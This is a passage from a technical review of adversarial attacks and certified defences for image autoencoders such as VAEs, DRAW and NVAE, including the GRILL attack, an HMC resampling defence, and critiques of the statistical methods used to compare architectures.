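Barrett and colleagues tested fully connected VAEs with a code of 10 numbers on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, using r = 8 and ε = 0.5. In every case, the margin measured with maximum damage attacks was larger than the certified one, often much larger. They plot the margins without listing them, but the formula gives the rough size of the certified ones. With ‖σ‖ = 0.1, one of their settings, the certified margin is about 0.22 when both limits are 5 and about 0.05 when both are 10. On MNIST, a distortion of 0.22 amounts to changing every pixel by two steps on a scale from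 0 to 255.

Under actual attacks, the VAEs with Lipschitz limits had larger measured margins on average than a standard VAE, and lower limits gave larger margins. But only limits of about 5 to 10 were useful. Lower limits made the reconstructions too poor, and higher ones left the VAEs about as robust as standard ones.

Xu, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training*, certify VAEs without Lipschitz limits or fixed standard deviations. Their method, CIVET, considers every image that can be made by changing the original's pixels within a set limit, and calculates the range of each mean and standard deviation in the resulting codes. It then finds a region that contains at least 95% of the samples from every such code. For a code of one number with a mean between 1 and 1.2 and a standard deviation of at most 0.1, the region runs from about 0.83 to 1.37.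 Passing the region through the decoder gives an upper limit on the reconstruction error for any sample in it, and training reduces that limit.

The next table compares the certified mean squared error with the error under the stronger of two attacks. The cap on pixel changes was 0.1 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and training | No attack | Attacked | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 0.0023 | 0.0873 | 0.1426 |
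| MNIST, on attacked images | 0.0025 | 0.0102 | 0.0648 |
| MNIST, CIVET | 0.0027 | 0.0078 | 0.0089 |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 0.0041 | 0.0801 | 0.2098 |
| CIFAR-10, on attacked images | 0.0043 | 0.0173 | 0.0760 |
| CIFAR-10, CIVET | 0.0062 | 0.0124 | 0.0153 |

The true worst case should lie roughly between the last two columns. For CIVET on MNIST, that range is narrow. For the VAE trained on attacked images, the certified error is more than six times the attacked error, so this VAE could be nearly as robust as CIVET's or far less robust. A certificate is informative mainly for a network trained to improve it, so certificates are a poor way to compare existing autoencoders. CIVET's training also took 296 minutes on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 for standard training.

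Xu and colleagues also used their own method to certify VAEs with Lipschitz limits. On MNIST, with a cap of 0.1, the certified error was 0.0253 and the error under attack was 0.0211. Because these values are close, much of the looseness in Barrett and colleagues' margins probably comes from their formula, and less from the networks.

### What a fixed r allows

Even a tight certificate guarantees only that the reconstruction stays within a distance r. Ten white pixels can turn a 3 into an 8, and they change the image by a distance of only about 3.2. Camuto and colleagues use an r of 4 on MNIST, and Barrett and colleagues use 8, so a VAE could satisfy either definition while an attacker changes the digit it reconstructs. A network that outputs the same grey blur for every image is also r-robust to every distortion.

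*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) proves a limit on how far the output can move, using any distance that roughly obeys the triangle inequality, as LPIPS does. The method adds random noise to the input many times, runs the network on each copy and returns an output near the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the results. If a slightly larger ball, tested with noise, also covers the results for every permitted distortion, the output for a distorted input cannot be far from the original output.

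Kumar and Goldstein certified a limit on how much the output of the image generator BigGAN can change, measured by LPIPS, when its latent code is perturbed. For autoencoders on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they used total variation distance, which compares the differences between neighbouring pixels and ignores a uniform change in brightness. The certified distance is three times the radius of the covering ball for total variation and ten times for LPIPS, so the LPIPS guarantee is looser. Both guarantees apply to the smoothed network, not the original, and hold with 99% confidence. With the standard settings, smoothing an image takes 10,000 noisy copies and certifying it takes a million more.

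## When a weak attack makes a model look robust

A certificate gives a lower limit on an autoencoder's robustness, and an attack gives an upper limit. If one attack brings a reconstruction halfway to the target with a distortion of size 3, the smallest distortion that can do so is at most 3, and a better attack may find one of size 2. An attack may therefore fail only because its search missed a distortion that works.

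For the AUDDC, where a low area means a successful attack, this gives

best possible attack ≤ best attack tried ≤ average of the attacks tried.

Averaging a strong attack with a weak one moves the score away from the true robustness. Linear interpolation between the points of a curve can slightly violate the first inequality.

### Two attacks on DRAW

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues attacked each network through its latent code and through its output, using the same image pairs for both. The table lists the average AUDDC, multiplied by 100, for the latent attack and then the output attack.

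| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 27 / 35 | 19 / 19 | 31 / 27 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 / 56 | 18 / 19 | 28 / 24 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 27 / 38 | 9 / 13 | 21 / 31 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 35 / 48 | 27 / 27 | 36 / 35 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 / 29 | 74 / 21 | 81 / 29 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 91 / 69 | 96 / 34 | 97 / 40 |

DRAW with attention and 16 steps looks almost invulnerable under the latent attack, but the output attack reduces its score from 96 to 34 on SVHN and from 97 to 40 on CelebA. Effective distortions existed, but the latent attack didn't find them.

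On MNIST, DRAW still scores 69 under the better of the two attacks, well above the 50 of an autoencoder that copies its input perfectly. A simple check would be to fade each original into its target, without any search. If DRAW reproduced the faded digits faithfully, the score would be about 50, and the 69 would mean that the attack's search had failed again.

The confidence intervals don't show whether an attack is weak. On SVHN they are 96 ± 2 for the latent attack and 34 ± 2 for the output attack. They measure how much the average might change with other image pairs, so a search that fails on every pair produces a very narrow interval.

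The reason the latent search fails on DRAW is unclear. At each step, DRAW's encoder receives the image and the difference between the image and what the network has painted so far. Tabacof and colleagues suggested in 2016 that this feedback might make DRAW more robust, but it may just make the latent attack harder to run. The code at step 5 depends on the random samples from steps 1 to 4, so the attacker's objective varies randomly between evaluations. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used a single optimiser, L-BFGS-B, which computes each update from the differences between successive gradients and works poorly with noise. With only one step, there are no earlier samples, and the latent attack does about as well as the output attack or better, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

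### What remains of recurrence and attention

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that DRAW's recurrence (painting in several steps) and its attention mechanism both make it more resistant to attack. Without attention, going from 1 step to 16 raises the average score under latent attack from 19 to 75, but under output attack the average goes from 27 to 26.

The next table compares their average over both attacks with a stricter score, which takes the lower of the two results on each dataset and then averages over the datasets.

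| | Both attacks, 1 step | Both attacks, 16 steps | Worst attack, 1 step | Worst attack, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attention | 23 | 51 | 19.0 | 26.3 |
| Attention | 35 | 71 | 32.3 | 47.7 |

Averaged over both attacks, recurrence adds 28 points without attention and 36 with it. Attention adds far less, 12 points without recurrence and 20 with it. Under the worst attack, recurrence adds only about 7 and 15 points, while attention still adds about 13 and 21.

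Without attention, the 16-step network scores 26.3, barely above the convolutional VAE's 25.7 and the simple VAE's 24.3. With attention, recurrence helps mostly on MNIST, where the worst score rises from 35 to 69, compared with 27 to 34 on SVHN and 35 to 40 on CelebA. The results still support the claims that attention helps and that the full DRAW model does best, but they give little evidence that recurrence helps much on its own.

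Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues did apply the stricter standard to their pictures, showing each network under its more successful attack. This was the latent attack for the two VAEs and the output attack for the 16-step DRAW models. DRAW with attention still looked the most resistant.

Neither attack is always stronger. Across the 18 combinations of network and dataset, the latent attack does better in 7, the output attack in 9, and they tie in 2. On MNIST the two attacks differ by 42 points on one network, but averaging over all networks hides this, since the averages are 47 and 46. In 2016, Tabacof and colleagues' output attacks gave blurred results, which could have suggested that outputs are hard to attack, but Kos and colleagues soon produced convincing digits with output attacks.

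### Gradients that fade on the way back

In *GRILL*, Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025, revised 2026) propose a more general reason why attacks on autoencoders stall. The attacker's search follows the gradient, which measures how much a small change to each pixel would raise the objective. A program computes the gradient by working back through the network from the reconstruction, multiplying by each layer's sensitivities in turn.

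An ill-conditioned layer stretches some directions far more than others, by factors called its singular values. If these are 2 and 0.001, a gradient passing back through the layer along the second direction shrinks to a thousandth of its size, and another such layer would shrink it to a millionth. The attack's search then either stops early or follows only the directions in which the gradient is still large enough to use.

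A tiny gradient correctly indicates that a tiny change to the input in that direction barely alters the reconstruction. But attacks use larger distortions, and a direction that is flat close to the original image may become steep a little further out. An attacker who never moves in that direction won't discover this.

The remedy in GRILL is a different objective. Write O for the distance between the clean and the attacked reconstruction, and δₖ for the distance between what layer k produces for the clean image and for the attacked one. For a network of n layers, the attacker's problem is

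maximise over d: O · (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁), with no pixel changing by more than c.

Call the sum in brackets S. Its early terms have gradients that pass through only a few layers, so a bad layer further on can't shrink them. The gradient of the product is

S·∇O + O·∇S,

whereas simply adding O and S would give ∇O + ∇S.

Suppose, as an invented example, that O is 0.01 with a gradient of size 0.001, and S is 10 with a gradient of size 5. If the attacker adds the two, the picture contributes 0.001 to the gradient and the layers contribute 5, so the search moves in the direction that changes the inner layers most, and the picture has almost no effect. If the attacker multiplies them, the picture contributes 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 and the layers contribute 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so the picture supplies a sixth of the total.

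Dividing the gradient of the product O·S by O·S gives ∇O/O + ∇S/S, which is the gradient of ln O + ln S. The attacker is in effect maximising relative growth, so doubling the damage to the picture counts as much as doubling the change in the layers, whatever units the two are in.

When the decoder blocks the gradient from the output, the inner layers still provide a direction for the search, but the product shrinks their gradient by multiplying it by O, which is then close to zero too. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues are therefore only partly right to argue that the inner layers keep the search going. The direction is probably enough in practice, since their optimiser, Adam, divides each pixel's gradient by its recent typical size. At the clean image, O and S are both zero and there is no direction to follow, so the search starts from a little random noise.

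### How much more damage GRILL does

The main experiments use universal attacks, in which a single distortion has to work on every image. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues measured the average L2 damage to the reconstructions over 2,000 images. They ran the attacks with L2, Wasserstein and cosine distances as objectives and compared the best version of GRILL with the best ordinary attack. In the table, DiffAE is an autoencoder that decodes with a diffusion model, TC-VAE is the β-TCVAE, and a masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The table's ranges cover the three largest caps reported for each network.

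| Network | Layers with near-zero singular values | Extra damage from GRILL |
|---|---|---|
| NVAE | Several | 38% to 57% |
| DiffAE | The last encoder layer | 14% to 16% |
| TC-VAE | None | 2% to 13% |
| β-VAE | None | −5% to 4% |
| Masked autoencoder | None | −1% to 0% |

The pattern fits the theory, apart from TC-VAE, where GRILL gained up to 13% with no bad layers to explain it. (On β-VAE and TC-VAE, the L2 version of GRILL has the same average damage at all three caps, to two decimals. One set is probably a copying error, but the cosine version gives TC-VAE almost the same gains.)

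Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues ran only encoder-based attacks on NVAE and DiffAE because decoding with them is so slow. The two networks with the largest gains therefore have no output attack for comparison. The output attack was much stronger on the 16-step DRAW models, so part of GRILL's lead on NVAE might disappear against an output attack.

A further test on NVAE is better evidence for the method. With the cap at 0.05, the damage rose steadily as the objective included more of the layers around the latent code, from 30% to all of them. Adding up the layer distances without multiplying did considerably less damage. The gradients were also less tightly bunched around zero with GRILL than with the latent attack. The shape of their distribution changed too, which is stronger evidence than the wider spread alone, because multiplying any objective by 10 spreads its gradients tenfold.

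The choice of distance can matter more than the choice between an ordinary attack and GRILL. On DiffAE with a cap of 0.22, the average damage was:

| Distance in the objective | Latent attack | GRILL |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | 45.1 | 44.6 |
| Cosine | 80.7 | 93.9 |

Someone who tried only L2 would have missed about half the damage and seen no benefit from GRILL. Kuzina and colleagues compared four measures of the gap between two codes on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and none consistently produced the strongest attack. The four were the L2 distance between the means, the KL divergence in each direction, and the average of those two divergences.

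Even GRILL's figures are upper limits on robustness, because a distortion tailored to one image can damage it at least as much as one that has to work on 2,000. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues present tailored attacks on autoencoders only as examples. In the NVAE examples, with the distortion capped at 0.03, the faces stayed recognisable under the latent attacks but often became unrecognisable under GRILL.

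### A defence that resamples the code

Weak attacks can flatter a defence as well as a network. The defence that Kuzina and colleagues published in 2022 leaves the trained VAE unchanged and corrects the code before decoding. It rests on the idea that an attack moves the code to a place that is improbable given the image. An attacked picture still looks like the original, so the codes that reproduce it best should be close to the original's code. To find them, the defender uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, or HMC, a method for drawing samples from a distribution:

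1. Encode the attacked image x + d and draw a code z.
2. Define an energy U(z) = −ln p(x + d|z) − ln p(z), which is low if z decodes to something like the input and is also probable under the prior.
3. Give z a random push and let it move in small steps, usually 20, with the gradient of U steering it towards lower energy.
4. Keep the new code if the total energy, including the energy of motion, has not risen. If it has risen by h, keep the new code with probability e⁻ʰ and otherwise return to the old one.
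5. Repeat the last two steps 500 to 2,000 times, depending on the model, and decode the result.

Kuzina and colleagues prove an upper bound on the distance between the corrected codes and the original's. The bound has one part for unfinished sampling, one for the encoder's ordinary error, and one that vanishes as the distortion shrinks. The last part describes only extremely small distortions, so the proof guarantees nothing for an attack of a given size.

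The measured improvement was large on MNIST and modest on Fashion MNIST. These are the MS-SSIM similarities between clean and attacked reconstructions, for 500 attacks on 50 originals:

| Dataset and cap on pixel changes | No defence | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.54 |

The defence is slow. With 1,000 repetitions, NVAE takes 63 seconds for one CelebA face instead of 0.4.

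The attackers in these experiments didn't know about the defence. Kuzina and colleagues consider this reasonable because HMC needs the decoder, which an attacker may not have. But in the compression scenario the attacker has a copy of the whole VAE.

Kuzina and colleagues tried one adaptive attack, which includes HMC in the attacker's objective. It failed, leaving the two reconstructions about as similar as the two inputs. When they allowed large distortions, the attack redrew a 4 as a 0 or a 9, which any viewer would notice. They attribute the failure partly to randomness, since each update of the distortion runs a new chain of samples that may take a different path. But this shows only that the search was difficult. An attacker with more computing time could average the gradient over many chains, and Kuzina and colleagues leave more sophisticated adaptive attacks to future work.

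### The defence against a stronger attack

Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues later ran such a test on their five networks. For each network, they aimed the best ordinary attack and the best version of GRILL at the defended reconstruction. The table gives the average L2 damage at the largest cap. The scale differs between networks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Network | Ordinary attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, HMC | GRILL, no defence | GRILL, HMC |
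|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVAE | 43.8 | 35.4 | 63.2 | 62.8 |
| DiffAE | 86.6 | 86.6 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| TC-VAE | 11.6 | 8.4 | 13.1 | 11.3 |
| β-VAE | 14.7 | 6.8 | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| Masked autoencoder | 246.5 | 229.1 | 243.4 | 227.6 |

On NVAE, the HMC defence reduces the damage from the ordinary attack by 19% and the damage from GRILL by less than 1%. On β-VAE, the two attacks are equally strong without the defence, but HMC reduces the effect of the ordinary attack by more than half and that of GRILL by 17%. Someone who compared the attacks only on the undefended β-VAE could easily have chosen the ordinary one and overestimated how well HMC protects the network.

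On NVAE, which Kuzina and colleagues had also defended, HMC offers almost no protection against the strongest attack tried so far. Some of the remaining damage may come from HMC's randomness rather than the attacks, since two runs on the same clean image would also differ somewhat. A measurement without an attack would show by how much. The new results don't overturn the MNIST scores, because Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues didn't test MNIST.

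### Testing for the worst case

A robustness test that takes these failures into account would go as follows:

1. Attack the reconstruction, the latent code and the product of output and layer distances. Where decoding is too slow for a full run, attack the output on a smaller sample of images.
2. Repeat each attack with several distances and several random starting points. If a larger cap ever leads to less damage, the search has failed and needs more steps or another optimiser.
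3. If the network has a defence, include it in the attacker's objective, and average the gradient over repeated runs if the defence is random. Run every attack again, including those that did poorly without the defence.
4. For each image or image pair, keep the result of the most damaging attack, and only then average over the dataset.

In the last step, choosing the stronger attack for each image pair before averaging can give a lower score than averaging first. Suppose that on two image pairs the latent attack has AUDDCs of 0.2 and 0.6, and the output attack has 0.6 and 0.2. Each attack averages 0.4, so choosing between the averages gives 0.4, but an attacker who can choose the method for each pair gets 0.2 on both. The worst-attack scores for DRAW above come from published averages, so choosing the stronger attack for each pair could only lower them or leave them unchanged.

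## Comparing architectures across MNIST, SVHN and CelebA

A strong attack gives a trustworthy score for one trained network on one set of images. Testing the general claim that attention makes autoencoders more robust requires a comparison across many networks and images. In 2018, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues compared 36 trained networks using more than nine million attack attempts.

### Five factors and 72 treatments

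They varied five factors:

- the dataset: MNIST, SVHN or CelebA
- the model: a simple VAE, a convolutional VAE, DRAW without attention or DRAW with attention
- the length of the latent code: small or large
- the number of steps: 1 or 16, for DRAW only
- the attack: latent or output

Each treatment combines a network setting, a dataset, a code length and an attack. The two VAEs have one setting each and the two DRAW models have two each, at 1 and 16 steps, which makes six network settings. With three datasets, two code lengths and two attacks, there are 6 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 72 treatments. Both attacks can use the same trained network, so only 36 networks are needed.

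For each dataset, Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues drew 20 image pairs at random from the test images and used the same 20 for every network. A treatment's score is its average AUDDC over the 20 pairs. AUDDC is the area under the distortion–distortion curve, and high values mean resistance to attack. The study's 72 treatments give 1,440 pair scores.

### ANOVA, interactions and Tukey's test

Analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the averages of several groups differ by more than chance would explain. It compares the variation in scores between the groups with the variation left over.

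Suppose network A scores 20, 30 and 40 on three image pairs, and network B scores 50, 58 and 72. Their averages are 30 and 60, each 15 away from the overall average of 45, so the variation between the networks is 6 × 15² = 1,350. The squared distances of the scores from their own network's average add up to 448. Dividing this by the four degrees of freedom (six scores minus two averages) gives 112. The ratio F is 1,350/112, or about 12. If the networks were equally robust, a ratio at least this large would occur about 2.6% of the time, so the p-value is 0.026.

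If both networks were tested on the same three image pairs, the analysis can also remove the differences between pairs. B beats A by a nearly constant margin of 30, 28 and 32, so the leftover variation shrinks from 448 to 4, F rises to 675 and p falls to 0.0015. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues used the same image pairs for each network for this reason. But the five factors they list do not include the image pair, so their published analysis may not have removed these differences.

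A multi-way ANOVA handles several factors at once and can also test for interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on the level of another. For example, attention and dataset interact if attention adds 20 points on one dataset and nothing on the others, but not if it adds 10 points on every dataset.

ANOVA indicates only that some averages differ, so a post-hoc test is needed to find which pairs do. Six network settings give 15 pairs to compare. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Tukey's test requires a larger gap than a single comparison would, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all 15 at 5%.

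Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues ran a multi-way ANOVA with second-order interactions (probably those between two factors), followed by Tukey's test. For every factor in their results table, all pairs of levels differed, with p below 0.015. The table averages over code length, so this finding doesn't cover that factor.

### The results and the claims

These are the average AUDDCs, multiplied by 100, with 95% confidence intervals:

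| Network | MNIST, latent | MNIST, output | SVHN, latent | SVHN, output | CelebA, latent | CelebA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple VAE | 27 ± 2 | 35 ± 2 | 19 ± 1 | 19 ± 1 | 31 ± 1 | 27 ± 1 |
| Convolutional VAE | 35 ± 3 | 56 ± 3 | 18 ± 1 | 19 ± 2 | 28 ± 1 | 24 ± 1 |
| DRAW, 1 step, no attention | 27 ± 1 | 38 ± 2 | 9 ± 1 | 13 ± 1 | 21 ± 2 | 31 ± 3 |
| DRAW, 1 step, attention | 35 ± 3 | 48 ± 4 | 27 ± 2 | 27 ± 2 | 36 ± 1 | 35 ± 1 |
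| DRAW, 16 steps, no attention | 71 ± 5 | 29 ± 3 | 74 ± 6 | 21 ± 2 | 81 ± 4 | 29 ± 2 |
| DRAW, 16 steps, attention | 91 ± 3 | 69 ± 4 | 96 ± 2 | 34 ± 2 | 97 ± 1 | 40 ± 1 |
| All networks | 47 ± 3 | 46 ± 2 | 41 ± 4 | 22 ± 1 | 49 ± 4 | 31 ± 1 |

Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues call SVHN the easiest dataset to attack and CelebA the hardest. In their results SVHN was the easiest, but MNIST was the hardest overall. Averaged over all networks and both attacks, MNIST scores 47 ± 2, CelebA 40 ± 2 and SVHN 31 ± 2. Counting only the more successful attack on each network gives the same order, with 37, 29 and 21. CelebA scores higher than MNIST only under the latent attack, by 49 to 47, which is well within the intervals. Under the output attack, no network scores higher on CelebA than on MNIST. Tukey's test did find a significant difference between the two datasets, but in the opposite direction to the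 one the paper's text describes.

The effect of convolutional layers depends on the dataset. The table shows the convolutional VAE's score minus the simple VAE's:

| Attack | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent | +8 | −1 | −3 |
| Output | +21 | 0 | −3 |

The convolutional VAE resisted the output attack better on MNIST, by 56 to 35, but slightly worse on CelebA, by 24 to 27. The averages over all datasets and attacks are 30 and 26, a significant difference by Tukey's test. Someone who read only those averages would choose the convolutional VAE to protect faces, although it did slightly worse on faces under both attacks.

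The interaction between architecture and dataset depends on the attack. The advantage of convolution is 24 points larger on MNIST than on CelebA under the output attack, but only 11 points larger under the latent attack. An ANOVA limited to two-factor interactions has no term for this difference, so it is included in the residual variation.

The claim about attention is much better supported. DRAW does better with attention than without it in all 12 comparisons that hold the dataset, number of steps and attack equal, by 4 to 40 points. Recurrence without attention has no such consistent effect under the output attack.

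### Factors that changed together

Differences in results between datasets may come from the images or from the model settings, which vary even where the factor names are the same. The small and large codes have 32 and 128 numbers on MNIST and SVHN, but 256 and 2,048 on CelebA. The convolutional VAE has an extra layer on CelebA, and DRAW's attention window is 8 pixels a side on MNIST, 16 on SVHN and 24 on CelebA. The MNIST networks also use a different formula for the probability of a pixel value.

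On CelebA, the DRAW models differ in size as well as in number of steps. The one-step version has 2,500 recurrent units and the 16-step version has 400, so the one-step version has about 39 times as many connections among those units. This difference in size could exaggerate or hide the effect of recurrence. DRAW also produces a code at every step, but the article gives a single code length without specifying whether it is per step or the total for all 16.

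Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues started from the usual settings and tuned each model a little until its clean reconstructions looked good. They suggest that better autoencoders may also resist attacks better. If so, a model that happened to be tuned better would make its architecture look more robust.

### Retraining with another seed

Two networks with the same design and training images still differ, because training starts from random weights and visits the images in random order. A random seed, the number that starts the computer's random-number generator, fixes these choices. Gondim-Ribeiro and colleagues don't report retraining with other seeds, so each setting has one network per dataset and code length. The scores therefore can't separate the effect of the architecture from chance differences between training runs.

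In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) measured this kind of luck for image generators. They trained 25 networks with the same recipe but different seeds, then computed FID for each network on ten separate sets of generated images. The standard deviation of FID was 0.44 between networks and 0.14 between image sets from the same network, so retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images. Generating more images per network cannot reduce the variation between networks.

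The random starting weights, the order of the images and the fresh noise added at each training step all contributed to the variation between the generators' scores. The noise contributed most, and VAE training also adds noise at every step. But the variation was only about 1.3% of the average score, and a similar percentage for autoencoders would leave most of the gaps between them intact. More worryingly, the clear gap between two of Lu and Chen's VAEs on MNIST disappeared when they scored the models again.

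The number of networks needed depends on the gap and on the spread between training runs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the usual 5% level, when retraining has standard deviation σ, each architecture needs about

n = 15.7 · σ²/δ² networks.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, gives the number of runs per method needed to confirm a gap when results have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A 5-point gap takes 16 runs, a 3-point gap 44 and a 2-point gap about 99. If AUDDCs varied as much, confirming the 3-point gap between the two VAEs on CelebA would take 44 networks of each kind. Confirming the 40-point effect of attention on the 16-step DRAW, under the output attack on MNIST, would take only a few.

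Intervals are also very wide when there are very few runs. With a standard deviation of 5 points, a 95% interval for one architecture's average would typically be ±45 points with two networks, ±12 with three, ±6 with five and ±4 with ten. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, reports an average half-width across its tasks of about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. A few runs can agree by luck, which makes the interval too narrow.

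Similar scores don't prove that two architectures are equally robust, either. On SVHN, both VAEs score 19 under the output attack. To claim they are equally robust, a researcher has to choose a margin in advance, such as 3 points, and show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examines an earlier comparison of two training methods with two runs each, where the scores were within 0.006 of each other and the margin was 0.01. With that few runs, even identical methods had only about a 3% chance of being confirmed as equal. An 80% chance required 12 runs.

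### Why 1,440 scores are not 1,440 networks

The 1,440 pair scores come from 36 networks and 60 image pairs. If a training run produces a weak network, all of that network's scores fall, and one unusually easy image pair can lower the scores of all 12 networks tested on it.

The published intervals seem to treat the scores as independent. The MNIST average is taken over 480 pair scores, and the results table implies that their standard deviation is about 22 points. The usual formula gives 1.96 × 22/√480 ≈ 2, which matches the published ±2. This calculation treats differences between architectures as random variation, even though the researchers chose the architectures deliberately, and it doesn't account for variation from retraining.

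Tukey's test has the same weakness if it runs on pair scores. The article does not specify whether the ANOVA used the 1,440 pair scores or the 72 averages. Suppose the test compares the six network settings using 240 pair scores each, with a residual standard deviation of 10 points. A gap of 2.6 points is then significant, so the 4-point gap between the two VAEs is too. If the observations are instead the six trained networks in each setting, with a standard deviation of 5 points, a gap must reach 8.8 points to be significant.

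ANOVA also assumes that the groups have similar variances. Each of the 36 cells in the table averages 40 pair scores (20 image pairs at two code lengths), so the interval widths can be compared directly. They range from ±1 to ±6, which means the variances differ at least 13-fold even after allowing for rounding. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, warns that unequal variances harm post-hoc tests even more than ANOVA.

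Part of the inequality comes from the limits of the scale. An AUDDC normally stays between 0 and 100, so a network averaging 97 has little room to vary, which helps explain its interval of ±1.

The problem is most obvious for success rates. If an attack succeeds on all 20 image pairs, the standard formula gives 100% ± 0. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for yes-or-no results. Both give a lower limit of about 84% here. In their simulations of language model tests, standard 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Their warning about small samples also applies to graded scores such as the AUDDC, although the two recommended formulas don't.

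### A model with image pairs and training runs

A mixed-effects model keeps the sources of variation apart. It combines fixed effects, which are the differences that a researcher wants to estimate, with random effects, which come from whichever networks and images happened to be in the experiment. For one dataset and one attack, the score of architecture m, training run s and image pair i is

y(m, s, i) = μ(m) + a(m, s) + b(i) + c(m, i) + e(m, s, i).

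- μ(m) is the architecture's true average, a fixed effect.
- a(m, s) is the luck of the training run, which shifts all of that network's scores.
- b(i) is the difficulty of the image pair for every network.
- c(m, i) is the extra difficulty of that pair for one architecture.
- e(m, s, i) is everything else, including the randomness of the attack.

Suppose two architectures have S networks each, and all the networks face the same I image pairs. The difference between their averages then has variance

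2σ²(a)/S + 2σ²(c)/I + 2σ²(e)/(S·I).

The general difficulty b(i) cancels because the pairs are the same. More image pairs shrink the last two terms but leave the first one untouched. As an invented example, let the standard deviations be 5 for a, 6 for c and 8 for e:

| Networks per architecture | Image pairs | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 7.7 |
| 1 | 200 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 3.0 |

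Using ten times as many networks cuts the error by more than half, whereas using ten times as many image pairs hardly reduces it. With one network of each kind, a researcher using only the 20 differences between pair scores would calculate a standard error of 3.2, less than half the true value. No analysis can correct this, because a(m, s) can't be separated from μ(m) with only one run per architecture.

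Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, applied nearly the same model to two kinds of game-playing agents, with training seeds in place of networks and game maps in place of image pairs. He trained 60 agents and tested each several times. About ten seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the success rate. Using a yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task would have required about a hundred seeds, because 76% of the variation in verdicts came from randomness in the tests. Labelling each attack on an autoencoder a success or failure could waste information in the same way.

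The same variances can show how reliable a comparison is overall. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (2023) uses a reliability coefficient, the share of the total variance that comes from the differences of interest. In the invented example, if the architectures' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 points, the coefficient is 0.77 with one network per architecture and 0.96 with ten.

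The term c(m, i) is part of the result if the claim is about exactly these 20 image pairs, but it counts as error if the claim is about all MNIST digits. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, draws this distinction for language models and notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. The guidance it announces, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses mixed models to separate the sources of variation and estimate each question's difficulty.

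As Knopov and Shvai point out, testing whether a result extends to other kinds of images requires several benchmarks, or an explicit model of how benchmarks arise, rather than more digits or more training runs.

### Ranking across datasets

For a claim about images in general, each dataset counts as one observation. Demšar recommends rank-based tests for comparisons across datasets, because scores from different datasets may not be comparable and one extreme dataset can dominate an average. For example, the convolutional VAE's average lead comes entirely from MNIST.

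For two models, he recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences between the models by size, ignoring their signs, and then adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses. With three datasets, there are 2³ = 8 equally likely patterns of wins and losses if the models are equally good. Even if one model wins on all three, the two-sided p-value is 2/8 = 0.25. It can first drop below 0.05 with six datasets, where the minimum is 2/64, or 0.031. (Demšar's table for a related test, which only counts wins, accepts five wins out of five at the 5% level. The exact two-sided probability is 0.0625.)

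For more than two models, he recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all the models on each dataset and compares their average ranks. Four models have 4! = 24 possible rankings, so three datasets have 24³ = 13,824 combinations. All three rankings agree in 24 of these, so the smallest possible p-value is 24/13,824, or about 0.0017. The usual chi-squared approximation gives 0.029 for the same result, so a study this small needs the exact tables.

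The 2018 rankings don't agree completely. These are the scores of the two VAEs and the two 16-step DRAW models under the more successful attack on each, with ranks in brackets:

| Network | MNIST | SVHN | CelebA | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAW, attention | 69 (1) | 34 (1) | 40 (1) | 1.00 |
| DRAW, no attention | 29 (3) | 21 (2) | 29 (2) | 2.33 |
| Simple VAE | 27 (4) | 19 (3) | 27 (3) | 3.33 |
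| Convolutional VAE | 35 (2) | 18 (4) | 24 (4) | 3.33 |

DRAW with attention ranks first on all three datasets, but three datasets are too few to support a general claim about the four models. The p-value from an exact Friedman test is about 0.075.

Even a significant Friedman test would leave little for a post-hoc test to find. The Nemenyi test, the rank-based counterpart of Tukey's, requires average ranks to differ by at least

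2.569 · √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

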